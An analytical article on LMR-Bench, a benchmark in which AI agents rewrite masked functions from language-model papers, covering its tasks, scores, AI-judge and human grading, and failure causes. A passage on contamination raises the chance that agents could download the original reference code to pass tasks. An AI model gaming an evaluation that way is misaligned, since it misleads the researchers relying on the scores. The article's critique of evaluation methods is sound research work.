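# LMR-Bench: testing whether AI agents can reproduce code from language-modeling papers

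## What LMR-Bench asks and how its tasks were built

LMR-Bench is a benchmark that measures how well AI systems turn the method in a research paper into working code. Each task uses a published paper, usually about language models, and the code its authors released. The contents of one function (a named block of code that does one job) are removed, and the AI system has to write them again using the paper as its guide. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents 28 such tasks from 23 papers.

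Yan and colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas posted a first version of the paper in June 2025. The final version appeared that November at EMNLP, a leading conference in natural language processing (NLP). The paper lists 14 authors, and the conference's catalogue entry adds a fifteenth, Juntong Ni. Both versions describe the same tasks and report the same main scores, but the November version adds a second round of AI grading and an experiment that removes parts of the material the AI system can read.

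Researchers often reimplement each other's methods to check a result or to compare a new method against an existing one. An AI system meant to help with research needs to be able to do this too. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, call faithful reproduction of existing work a critical skill for AI that assists science. Yan and colleagues add that earlier systems for automating research mostly ran experiments on ideas they had generated themselves, which does not closely resemble real research. Published methods with working code are also useful for building tests because a correct answer already exists.

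Reproducing a paper's code is harder than copying out a formula because papers reduce a method to a few equations or an outline and leave small decisions to the reader. The code that implements the method also often depends on several other files.

Yan and colleagues tested language models in two settings. In standard prompting, the model answers once, using a single prompt that contains the text of the paper, the file with the gap, an instruction and related code from other files. In the agent setting, the model runs in a loop with tools that let it open files, run code and revise what it has written. OpenHands, a type of software called a scaffold, supplies the tools and the loop. It receives a folder with the paper's PDF and the whole repository (the project's code files), plus an instruction that names the function to write.

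Unit tests, an AI judge and human reviewers all assess the function an agent writes. A unit test is a small program that runs the function on fixed inputs and checks its output. The AI judge is a language model that compares the function with the original. A task counts as solved only if every unit test passes, and by that standard the best result in mid-2025 was 12 tasks out of 28.

### From paper to task

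Twelve NLP researchers, all co-authors according to the main text, chose the papers. Their guidelines were to search the previous five years of NLP conferences, such as ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, EACL and COLING. A paper had to propose a method, which ruled out surveys and papers about benchmarks. It needed an up-to-date official repository with most known issues resolved. It also had to explain the method clearly and in enough detail to implement, and the method had to be more than a basic trick such as adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt. The team checked every candidate by hand before further work.

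These criteria favour the models. Much of the trouble in real reproduction comes from papers that leave out a crucial detail or whose code no longer runs, and LMR-Bench excludes such papers. This is reasonable, since otherwise nobody could tell whether a failure was due to the model or the paper, but it means the scores measure reproduction under good conditions.

Next, an annotator ran the official code to confirm that it worked. Research code often breaks on a new machine because it relies on particular versions of other software, so for each paper the annotator wrote a recipe for a Docker container, an isolated software environment that behaves the same way on any computer. The recipe starts from a standard environment for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and adds whatever the repository's instructions specify. If errors remained after the annotator's repairs, the team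 dropped the repository. During grading, each new function also runs in its own container.

Once the code was running, the annotator picked an algorithm from the paper and found the lines that implement it. If those lines were not already in their own function, the annotator refactored the code, rearranging it without changing what it does, to put the algorithm in one self-contained function with clearly defined inputs and outputs. The annotator then added comments describing the function's purpose, its inputs and outputs, the other parts of the repository it relies on, and any extra steps, such as a call to an outside service.

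After that, the annotator wrote the instruction for the model, saved the original function as the reference solution and deleted its working lines from the repository, leaving a masked function. In the examples that Yan and colleagues print, the function's name, arguments and explanatory comment remain, so the model has a description of what the function takes in and what it must produce. This helps a good deal, because someone who starts from the paper alone must first decide how to divide the method into functions, as agents have to do in PaperBench, a benchmark from the same year that supplies no code.

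The annotators built the tests last, with about three cases per task. They took inputs from the paper's original datasets and recorded the outputs of the official code. Language models helped write the tests, and people reviewed them. Since two correct programs can give slightly different outputs, each task has its own checker. For a task about optimization, the checker measures the numerical difference between the new output and the recorded one. For a task about prompts, where the output is text, it requires a minimum BERTScore, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. With so few cases, a wrong function can pass because none of them triggers its error.

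Yan and colleagues sort the tasks into nine categories and give the share of each as a percentage. The shares correspond to these counts:

| Category | Tasks | What the work involves |
|---|---|---|
| Training objectives and optimization | 7 | Loss functions and algorithms that steer training |
| Evaluation metrics | 5 | Numerical scores for generated text |
| Information extraction | 3 | Pulling structured facts out of free text |
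| Data augmentation | 3 | Making additional training examples |
| Decoding and search | 3 | Choosing a model's output as it generates text |
| Interpretability | 3 | Examining a model's internals and the reasons for its decisions |
| Neural network modules | 2 | Building blocks of a network |
| Feature learning and representation | 1 | Turning text into vectors |
| Prompt engineering and instruction tuning | 1 | Prompts, or fine-tuning, to control behaviour |

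The two largest categories contain 12 of the 28 tasks. Yan and colleagues defend the imbalance by saying that these areas are abstract and demand precision. Functions in these areas also tend to return a number, which makes them easy to test. No category has enough tasks to support a claim that models are better at one kind of task than another.

### One task in full: the DPO loss

Task 1 comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, a method for training a language model on human preferences. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. The DPO loss compares the model in training with a frozen reference model, normally the same model before this stage of training.

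The instruction begins "Implement the preference_loss function in trainers.py based on the DPO loss" and points to the paper and the repository for that loss. It also lets the model ignore three parameters that switch on variants of the method. The task's record has a space for relevant code from other files, and here the space is empty, because everything the function needs arrives through its arguments. With the variants off, the correct answer comes down to one line:

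loss = −log σ(β × h)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and h measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one:

h = [log π(preferred) − log π_ref(preferred)] − [log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected)]

In this formula, π(preferred) is the probability the model in training assigns to the preferred answer, and π_ref(preferred) is the probability the reference model assigns to it. If training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 0.3 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 0.2, h is 0.5. The researcher chooses β (beta), and a higher value keeps the model closer to the reference model during training. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default.

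OpenHands, running the model o4-mini, worked out h correctly and then divided by beta where it should have multiplied:

loss = −log σ(h / β)

The code runs without complaint and looks plausible. Its numbers are far off at the values of beta that people use:

| β | h | Correct loss | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.668 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.718 | 5.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.576 | 0.313 |
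| 1 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

At h = 0, before the model has learned anything about a pair, both formulas give 0.693. With beta at 0.1 and h at 0.5, the correct loss is still close to that value, while the agent's loss is almost zero. Training on that pair would continue with the correct loss but nearly stop with the agent's. Dividing by 0.1 is the same as multiplying by 10, so a researcher who used the agent's function with beta at 0.1 would in effect run DPO with beta at 10.

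The two formulas agree in the last row because multiplying by 1 and dividing by 1 give the same result. The wrong function would therefore pass a unit test that used only beta = 1. Whether the tests catch this kind of error depends on which values the annotator recorded.

Yan and colleagues classify the mistake as incomplete comprehension of the problem's context. The agent had the relevant information. Rafailov and colleagues print the correct loss as PyTorch code in an appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization*, which was in the agent's folder. The agent could also have checked its code against the comment in the masked function. According to that comment, the reference model drops out as beta approaches zero, but in the agent's version the opposite happens. The error may have come from the comment's description of beta as a "temperature parameter", because in machine learning a temperature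 is usually a divisor.

OpenHands with GPT-4o made the same mistake as o4-mini on another LMR-Bench task, which covers the loss from *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024). That paper proposed a variant of DPO that works token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The agent's function divided by beta and had other errors, and the comment in it also uses the word "temperature".

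### Where the account is loose

Yan and colleagues name only NLP conferences as their sources, but DPO appeared at NeurIPS and its token-level variant at ICML, both general machine-learning conferences. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which introduced a third preference loss in the benchmark, also appeared at NeurIPS. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) did appear at ACL, but in July 2025, a month after the first version of LMR-Bench came out, so the annotators must have worked from a preprint. Another task covers a loss whose comment describes altered views of the same image, which has little to do with language.

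The 28 tasks are therefore not a sample of recent NLP research in any strict sense, though this doesn't make the grading wrong. The overlap between tasks matters more than the venues. DPO, its token-level variant and SimPO are closely related methods, and a model that misreads the role of beta in one is likely to misread it in another. The 28 tasks thus provide somewhat less independent evidence than 28 unrelated tasks would.

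The reported numbers of annotators are also inconsistent. In the main text, Yan and colleagues report 12 annotators, all co-authors, and refer to an appendix for details. The appendix instead describes a panel of 30 specialists from various institutions who annotated a random sample of 40 papers, with three experts examining each paper independently. The panel is twice the size of the author list, and the finished benchmark has only 23 papers. The 40 may have been candidates, of which 23 passed the checks, but that is a guess. The first version of the paper gives the same two annotator counts, so the later revision did not resolve the discrepancy.

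According to the appendix, each specialist met at least two of three conditions: a doctorate or several peer-reviewed publications, two first-author papers at leading venues within five years, and experience reviewing for such venues or comparable standing in research. Annotating one paper took about five hours on average, or roughly 115 hours for the benchmark's 23 papers. The total would be three times that if each of the three experts spent the full five hours. Yan and colleagues describe the effort of annotation as the main limitation of their work. It requires PhD-level expertise, which makes the benchmark hard to enlarge, and they leave automating even part of the process as an open problem.

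## How many tasks the models completed

Yan and colleagues tested three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, released in 2024, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both released in April 2025. They chose GPT-4o to represent general-purpose models, GPT-4.1 to represent models for complex tasks, and o4-mini to represent reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each model attempted the 28 tasks both with standard prompting and as an agent in OpenHands.

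### What each setting supplied

In standard prompting, the model must return only the code of the named function, and it cannot run that code or see an error message. A program called PyMuPDF extracts the paper's text from the PDF beforehand, and the related code comes from a list in the task's record, so the model doesn't have to look for it.

In the agent setting, Yan and colleagues let OpenHands use any available method, but the agent itself has to extract readable text from the PDF, find the right file and decide which other files matter.

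The paper leaves out several details of these runs. Yan and colleagues say that the unit tests ran in Docker containers, but not whether the agent worked in one too. If it didn't, it may have had to install the repository's software before it could try out its code. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, list what a reader needs to repeat an agent run, including the scaffold's version, the stopping rule and the date. Yan and colleagues give neither the version nor the stopping rule, and the only clue to the date is an error log from 16 May 2025 in their appendix. Such gaps are common. The eight well-known agent benchmarks that Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored on disclosure averaged 0.38 out of 1, though only one person did the scoring.

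### The scores

| Model | Setting | Tasks passed (of 28) | Unit-test accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Standard prompting | 11 | 39.3% | 24–58% |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard prompting | 12 | 42.9% | 27–61% |
| o4-mini | Standard prompting | 12 | 42.9% | 27–61% |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 7 | 25.0% | 13–43% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenHands | 9 | 32.1% | 18–51% |
| o4-mini | OpenHands | 10 | 35.7% | 21–54% |

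The intervals in the last column do not come from Yan and colleagues, who report no error bars and no repeated runs. They are Wilson intervals, a standard way to put a range around a percentage. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared several methods on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. The usual method assumes that averages follow a bell curve, and on small benchmarks its ranges contained the true score less often than they should. The Wilson interval held up well. For a score p on n tasks, it is:

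[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 tasks out of 28 this gives 0.437 ± 0.172, or about 27% to 61%.

If the 28 tasks were a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks, the best models in the table might solve between about a quarter and three-fifths of that pool. The true range is probably wider, because the formula treats the tasks as independent and some of them overlap.

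Each task counts for 3.6 percentage points, so small differences look larger than they are. With standard prompting, GPT-4o passed only one task fewer than the other two models, though Yan and colleagues call it the weakest of the three.

### Whether the agents did worse

All three models passed fewer tasks as agents than with standard prompting: four fewer for GPT-4o, three for GPT-4.1 and two for o4-mini. Yan and colleagues call the decrease slight but also take it as a sign that agents have trouble with whole repositories.

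Overlapping intervals don't settle whether the decrease is real, because both settings used the same tasks. The relevant evidence is which tasks a model passed in one setting and failed in the other, but the paper does not give results task by task. The best case for the paper's interpretation is that GPT-4o, as an agent, failed four tasks it had passed with standard prompting and gained none. If the setting made no difference, each of those four tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, and all four would change in the same direction one time in eight (p = 0.125), which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The same calculation gives p = 0.25 for GPT-4.1 and 0.5 for o4-mini. Any gains would weaken the case further. For example, five losses and one gain for GPT-4o would give p = 0.22.

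A better argument for a real decrease is that all three models passed fewer tasks as agents. Together they passed 35 of 84 attempts with standard prompting and 26 of 84 as agents. If that drop came from nine losses and no gains, it would be very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). If it came from 14 losses and 5 gains, the result would be borderline (p = 0.06). Both p-values overstate the evidence, because a task that all three agents failed for the same reason would count three times.

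Agents also give different results from one run to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that ask for fixes to real software. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results varied even at a temperature of zero, which should make a model's choice of words deterministic. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and led to different solutions. One agent averaged 34.4%, close to the OpenHands scores on LMR-Bench. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% in all five.

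That agent's score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, or 7.5 tasks out of 500. If LMR-Bench tasks are equally unpredictable, the standard deviation is 7.5 × √(28/500), or about 1.8 tasks, for one run of 28 tasks, and about 2.5 tasks for the difference between two runs. Two runs with the same setup could therefore easily differ by two or three tasks, and a difference of four would not be unusual.

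Repeated runs would help detect small differences, and they are cheap on a benchmark this small. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on 500 tasks takes about nine runs. By the same arithmetic, LMR-Bench would need three or four runs in each setting to detect a gap of four tasks, and about twelve to detect a gap of two. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published findings, ran OpenHands with o4-mini three times on each task and reported the standard deviation.

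Even if the gap is real, its cause is unclear, because the agents had tools but lacked the extracted text and preselected code provided in the other setting. The scaffold also matters. On CORE-Bench, another test of reproduction, changing only the scaffold raised a model's score sharply. The scores therefore do not support the claim that tools generally make models worse at this work.

### Removing the repository

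The experiment that Yan and colleagues added in November 2025 is an ablation, which takes part of a system away to see how much it contributed. They ran the agents with only the paper, and then with the paper and the file that contains the gap. These are the numbers of tasks passed:

| Model in OpenHands | Paper only | Paper and target file | Full repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 7 | 7 |
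| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 11 | 11 | 10 |

With either change, every score stayed within one task of its full-repository level. Yan and colleagues suggest that most of the target functions need little from other files. This is plausible, since the annotators rearranged some of the code into self-contained functions when they built the tasks. They also mention larger variance in o4-mini's results and link it to a higher temperature. But they give no temperature values, and measuring variance would take repeated runs.

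The ablation fits poorly with the introduction's claim that code spread over interdependent files is one of the two main difficulties of reproduction. The results section also lists repository-level understanding among the key areas for improvement. If most tasks can be done without the other files, low scores are weak evidence that the models have trouble understanding repositories.

Some tasks may still have needed the repository, even though the ablation shows that these agents gained almost nothing from it. Each agent failed between 18 and 21 tasks with the full repository. Some of those tasks may depend on code in other files, and an agent that can't find or use that code will fail whether or not the repository includes it.

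In the ablation, agents given only the paper and the target file had nearly the same material as the standard prompt and no large repository to search. They still passed only 7, 8 and 11 tasks, against 11, 12 and 12 with standard prompting. Searching the repository therefore probably explains little of the gap for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Some of the gap may come from having to read the PDF, since the standard prompt already included the paper's text, and some may be chance.

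The paper-only results are also puzzling because the agents no longer had the target file, which shows what arguments each function takes and what it returns. A unit test calls a function with particular arguments in a particular order. In the DPO task, for example, the function has to accept four sets of log-probabilities and return three results. Yan and colleagues don't explain how the agents learned these details. The instruction may have included them in this experiment, or the models may have remembered the original code.

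### What the models may have seen before

Contamination, the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data, is a serious possibility because LMR-Bench uses published papers and public code. The DPO paper and its repository, for instance, date from 2023, about two years before GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came out. A model that passes a task may be partly recalling the answer. Recall would also explain the ablation result, since a model that remembers a function doesn't need the rest of the repository. Contamination matters less for the comparison between settings because both used the same models.

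Models can fail even on well-known formulas. The DPO loss is among the best known in the benchmark, and o4-mini still got it wrong when working as an agent with the paper in its folder.

Exposure also varies from task to task. *Native Sparse Attention* first appeared in February 2025, after GPT-4o's release. An agent also failed that task, but Yan and colleagues do not name the model behind it. Comparing scores on older and newer papers would give some idea of how much recall matters, but that requires results for each task.

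Agents might also find the answers online, because the original repositories are public and an agent that can run commands may be able to download them. In *ReproAgent*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) followed PaperBench's blacklist of official repositories when they searched for related code. Yan and colleagues mention no such rule, but the low scores suggest that their agents rarely, if ever, downloaded the original code.

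### Scores since 2025

No LMR-Bench score for a newer model has turned up in later papers. *NatureBench* (2026) discusses the benchmark as related work, and *SA-Bench* (2026) cites it. Yan and colleagues list a leaderboard on the project's GitHub page, where other teams' results would most likely appear.

Hu and colleagues also cite LMR-Bench, but they tested their own reproduction system on PaperBench Code-Dev, where an agent has to write a paper's whole codebase. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model from Anthropic, the system averaged 73.7 out of 100. PaperBench Code-Dev gives partial credit, so this score can't be converted into a number of LMR-Bench tasks. But a model that can do this much of a larger job would probably pass well over 12 of the 28 LMR-Bench tasks.

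A high score from a newer model would be harder to interpret than the 2025 results. The benchmark's data are public and each task's folder includes the reference solution, so a model trained after June 2025 may have seen the answers there as well as in the original repositories.

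## What the AI judge, human reviewers and run logs add

The unit tests don't show how close a failed function came to being correct, or whether a passing function would work on other inputs. Yan and colleagues therefore also had an AI judge and human reviewers grade the functions, and they studied the agents' failures and run logs.

### How the judge and the reviewers worked

The judge was GPT-4.1, so it graded its own code as well as code from the other two models. It received the task instruction, the reference solution and the new code, but not the paper, and it could not run the code. Its task was to compare the new code with the reference solution and look for faulty logic, neglected edge cases (unusual inputs, such as an empty list) and small mistakes.

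The judge assigns one of three labels. "Logically incorrect" means the core algorithm is wrong. "Logically correct" means the algorithm is right but the code has other mistakes or omissions, so it is a failing grade despite its name. "Completely correct" means the code does everything the instruction asks, without errors. The judge gives its label first, then two to four short reasons.

The human reviewers used the same labels. They worked from shared criteria, wrote a brief justification for each grade and took about ten minutes per function. The first version of the paper mentions four reviewers, and the ethics statement describes everyone who evaluated code as a co-author. Yan and colleagues don't say whether the reviewers knew the test results or which model had written the code, and knowing either could have influenced the grades.

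### What each grader accepted

This table gives the number of functions, out of 28, that passed the tests or that a grader called completely correct:

| Model | Setting | Passed the tests | Accepted by reviewers | Accepted by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Standard prompting | 11 (39.3%) | 7 (25.0%) | 5 (17.9%) |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard prompting | 12 (42.9%) | 9 (32.1%) | 2 (7.1%) |
| o4-mini | Standard prompting | 12 (42.9%) | 10 (35.7%) | 7 (25.0%) |
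| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 7 (25.0%) | 6 (21.4%) | 2 (7.1%) |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenHands | 9 (32.1%) | 9 (32.1%) | 5 (17.9%) |
| o4-mini | OpenHands | 10 (35.7%) | 11 (39.3%) | 10 (35.7%) |

Of all 168 functions, 61 passed the tests, the reviewers accepted 52 and the judge accepted 31. The gap between the tests and the judge is widest for GPT-4.1 with standard prompting, where 12 functions passed and the judge accepted only 2. The judge must therefore have rejected at least 10 functions that had passed, and the reviewers, who accepted 9, must have rejected at least 3.

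The three grading methods also produced different results on whether agents did worse than standard prompting. With standard prompting, 35 functions passed the tests, compared with 26 with OpenHands. The reviewers accepted 26 in each setting, while the judge accepted 14 with standard prompting and 17 with OpenHands. Yan and colleagues conclude that agents understand papers better but struggle to write code that passes the tests. They may be right, since a function with the right algorithm can still fail a test by returning its results in the wrong order. But the judge accepted only three more functions from the agents, and the reviewers accepted no more. It is safer to conclude that the drop in test scores, which was already uncertain, did not appear in the reviewers' or the judge's results.

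### Three labels or two

In the November version, Yan and colleagues reduced the judge's labels to "completely correct" and "not completely correct." The number of functions judged completely correct rose from 2 to 6 for GPT-4.1 with standard prompting and from 5 to 8 for GPT-4.1 in OpenHands. No other result changed by more than one function. Merging the two failing labels could not have changed these counts, so the judge must have graded the code again.

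Yan and colleagues suspect bias because GPT-4.1 was itself the judge. The usual concern is that such judges score their own work too high. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures this self-preference as the difference between the score a judge gives its own output and a trusted "gold" score for the same output. If the human reviewers' grades are the gold standard, GPT-4.1 scored its own work too low. With three labels, it accepted 7 fewer of its own standard-prompting functions than the reviewers did. With two labels, it accepted 3 fewer, the same gap as for GPT-4o and o4-mini. The three-label gap is therefore the unusual one, and it points away from self-preference.

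A judge's bias is also hard to separate from its ability. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that models that do a task more accurately also tend to grade it more accurately. A model that misunderstands a method may write the function badly and then misjudge it for the same reason.

The change of labels may explain part of the shift. With three labels, the judge could put a nearly correct function in the middle category, and it put 8 of GPT-4.1's standard-prompting functions there, more than for any other configuration. With two labels, it had to accept or reject them. The new labels can't be the whole explanation, because the judge had also put 6 of o4-mini's functions in the middle category, and o4-mini's total stayed at 7. Chance may also have played a part. Yan and colleagues don't report grading the same code twice with the same prompt, which would have shown how much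 the verdicts vary.

Other research has also found AI judges sensitive to such details. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) asked judges to pick the better of two answers and added irrelevant remarks to the prompt. When a remark attributed the correct answer to a well-known model, without changing the answers themselves, a GPT judge's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when choosing between unit tests but rose from 82.9% to 86.3% when choosing between code repairs. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well models grade other models' use of tools, compared a three-level grading scale with a two-level one. The judges' rankings on the two scales were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03), partly because a rule counted every middle verdict as correct on the two-level scale.

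Using a judge that was not one of the tested models would at least have removed the suspicion of self-grading. *SA-Bench* used GPT-5.5, which was not among the models it tested. In a check of 200 verdicts, that judge matched human assessment about 87% of the time.

### How often the judge and the reviewers agreed

Yan and colleagues report that the judge and the reviewers chose the same label for 62.5% of the functions and directly opposed labels for 9.5%. These percentages correspond to 105 and 16 of the 168 functions. The remaining 47 would then be milder disagreements, in which only one of the two chose the middle label.

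Agreement of 62.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because both graders often chose "logically incorrect". Two graders who assigned labels at random, in the same overall proportions, would agree on about 39% of the functions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it is:

(0.625 − 0.394) / (1 − 0.394) ≈ 0.38

Yan and colleagues also say that total agreement exceeds 70%, but they don't reconcile this with the 62.5%. They may have counted only whether each grader called a function completely correct, though this is a guess based on the fact that merging the two failing labels can only raise agreement.

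When the human reviewers and the AI judge disagreed, it was nearly always because the reviewers called a function correct and the judge did not, according to the first version of the paper. The only exception involved code that failed to run. Two of the four reviewers disagreed with the judge more often than the others, in 16% of cases on average, mainly over particular papers.

Yan and colleagues think the AI judge gives too much weight to whether code resembles the reference solution, while human reviewers are too generous with unfamiliar code that looks plausible and often label it "logically correct" even when its output is wrong.

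The judge's prompt asks for reasons, which may also have made the judge stricter. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave GPT-4o correct solutions to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and asked whether each met its written requirement. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of them when it only had to answer yes or no, and 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer. Requiring an explanation also reduced the rate at which it accepted buggy code from 2.4% to zero. Jin and Chen gave their judges no reference solution, so the size of the effect may differ on LMR-Bench.

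### Whether the judge improves on the tests

Yan and colleagues argue for using tests and a judge together. Any correct approach passes the tests, however the code is written. A judge can detect poor readability or a subtle error that no test triggers, and it can check whether the code follows the instruction. The first version of the paper also says that the two methods together approximate human judgment well and validate the evaluation, but the final version omits that sentence.

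The argument is sound in principle. A set of about three test cases can miss an error, such as the division by beta in the DPO task, that a careful reader would see at once. *SA-Bench* makes a similar point about agents that rely on running their code, since a program can run without errors and still implement the wrong algorithm.

An AI judge can miss such errors too. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that in 37% of the cases it examined where judges approved wrong code, the judge had overlooked a bug. In 19% of the cases where judges rejected correct code, they did so because they misread code statements.

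A judge that works from a single reference solution has another weakness, because the same calculation can be written in several ways. For example, −log σ(x) and log(1 + e^−x) are equal for every x, but a judge that looks for resemblance to the first may reject a function that uses the second. Closeness to the original code also matters little to a researcher who wants a working version of the method.

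The paper doesn't include a table showing how many functions passed the tests but failed with the judge, and the reverse, which would help to settle how much the judge adds. Until there is better evidence, the test results deserve more weight than the judge's totals, and a rejection by the judge is most useful as a reason for a person to recheck the code. More test cases would also help, and they should be easy to add, because the annotators already have the original function and can run it on new inputs to record the outputs.

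### Why the agents failed

Yan and colleagues sorted the agents' failures into five causes:

| Cause | Share | Failed runs | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete comprehension | 43.1% | 25 | The agent gets the general idea but omits details, such as when to stop |
| Fragile code | 27.6% | 16 | Syntax errors, faulty logic or mishandled edge cases |
| Cross-file retrieval | 13.8% | 8 | The agent overlooks constants or functions elsewhere in the project |
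| Paper parsing | 10.3% | 6 | Formulas come out of the PDF garbled or incomplete |
| Policy errors | 5.2% | 3 | A usage filter stops the run, or the model refuses or loses track |

The run counts are inferred. The three agents passed 26 of 84 attempts, which leaves 58 failures, and the published percentages all match whole numbers out of 58.

In the largest group of failures, the agent did not turn a description into exact steps. Similarly, in *SA-Bench*, a later benchmark where agents write a paper's whole codebase, 40.8% of the requirements that scored zero had related code that did not do what the paper specified.

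The causes aren't clearly separated. Yan and colleagues attribute the DPO mistake to incomplete comprehension. An agent made the same mistake in the token-level task, but they use that task as their example of fragile code, citing a different error. Their example of a parsing failure is the Native Sparse Attention task, in which the function should restrict the model's attention to selected blocks of text. The agent's function never uses the arguments that identify those blocks. A garbled PDF can't fully explain this, because the comment in the masked function explains those arguments.

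The SimPO task illustrates cross-file retrieval. Its loss needs two settings, beta and a target margin (the amount by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected one's). Both were stored in the class (a bundle of related data and functions) that contains the masked function. The agent left out beta and made up a margin of 1.0, noting in a comment that the margin could be a setting. The agent may not have needed to open another file to find the right values.

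The function has another error, unrelated to retrieval. SimPO scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens. The function receives one number per answer, but the agent averaged again across all the answers in the batch. This merges separate training examples into one, so the function would have been wrong even with the correct settings.

In one of the runs with policy errors, OpenAI's usage filter flagged the agent's prompt and stopped the run before the agent had written the required loss function for comparing images. Yan and colleagues think OpenHands triggered the filter by revising the prompt. They name GPT-4o as the model, but the error message links to OpenAI's advice on prompting reasoning models, so the run may have used o4-mini instead. The failure doesn't reflect the agent's coding skill, and a rerun would have been a fairer test. However, counting all three runs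 with policy errors as successes would raise the scores only slightly, to 29 of 84 attempts passed.

### Actions and folder structure

In the run logs, just over half of GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's actions ran code or commands, compared with 19% of o4-mini's. Messages, which include written reasoning, made up 38% of o4-mini's actions. OpenHands has an action that marks a task as finished, but o4-mini used it only three times, and the paper doesn't explain how its other runs ended.

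Yan and colleagues use these logs to suggest that the ratio of thinking to running code best predicts success, but they also state that the distribution of actions is unrelated to success. These claims conflict because the ratio is part of the distribution. For o4-mini, the logs contain 2.8 messages for every code-running action on tasks it passed and 1.5 on tasks it failed, but a few long runs could produce that difference. GPT-4.1 had a ratio close to zero on both passed and failed tasks, yet passed nearly as many tasks as o4-mini, so the ratio doesn't explain the difference between models.

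Yan and colleagues also analyzed how the repositories are organized, using logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of success change with several factors at once. Deeper folders were associated with more success (coefficient 0.80, p = 0.001), and more branching into subfolders with less (coefficient −0.68, p = 0.003). Each extra unit of depth multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2, but the paper doesn't define the unit or say whether success means passing the tests.

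The p-values are too low because they are calculated as if every run were independent evidence. All three models worked on the same 28 tasks, so a task that they all fail for reasons unrelated to its folders is counted three times as evidence that the folders matter. In the extreme case where the models always succeed or fail together, the correct standard errors would be √3 times larger, and the p-values would rise to about 0.06 for depth and 0.08 for branching. Some tasks also share a repository, which weakens the evidence further.

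Folder structure is also unlikely to cause success, since the agents scored about the same when Yan and colleagues removed the repository. Folder depth may correlate with another feature of a project that affects success, such as how well known its code is.

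## How LMR-Bench compares with PaperBench, RE-Bench and similar tests

Several other benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 also test whether AI agents can do technical research work, and they differ mainly in how much of the work they leave to the agent. In CORE-Bench, the agent only has to run existing code. *SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) removes one function from a project, as LMR-Bench does. AutoExperiment, introduced in *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025), removes up to five. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) supplies no code. RE-Bench, from the AI evaluation organization METR, gives the agent a working solution to improve.

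| Test | What the agent receives | What it must produce | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | A paper's code, data and README file | Answers to questions about the code's output | Comparison with known answers |
| LMR-Bench | A paper and its repository with a function removed | The missing function | Unit tests, an AI judge and human reviewers |
| SciReplicate-Bench | A paper, the works it cites and its repository with a function removed | The missing function | Ten test cases per task |
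| AutoExperiment | A paper without its numerical results, its repository with one to five functions removed, and the command that runs the experiment | The missing functions and the experiment's results | Results within 5% of the original code's |
| PaperBench | A paper and clarifications from its authors | A whole codebase that reproduces the results | An AI judge with a detailed rubric |
| RE-Bench | An open-ended engineering task with a working baseline | A better solution | A scoring function on most tasks |

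### Tests that remove functions

SciReplicate-Bench came out two months before LMR-Bench and is the benchmark most similar to it. It has 100 tasks from 36 NLP papers, all published in 2024. Xiang and colleagues chose recent papers to reduce contamination, while LMR-Bench accepts papers up to five years old. They also spent about 12 hours annotating each paper, compared with five for LMR-Bench, and removed all randomness from the code so that a correct function gives the same result every time.

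The best score on SciReplicate-Bench was 39%, close to the best on LMR-Bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved it in a system of two agents, one that reads the paper and its references and another that searches the repository and runs code. GPT-4o solved 4% of the SciReplicate-Bench tasks without tools and 27% with both agents, but on LMR-Bench it passed fewer tasks as an agent than with standard prompting.

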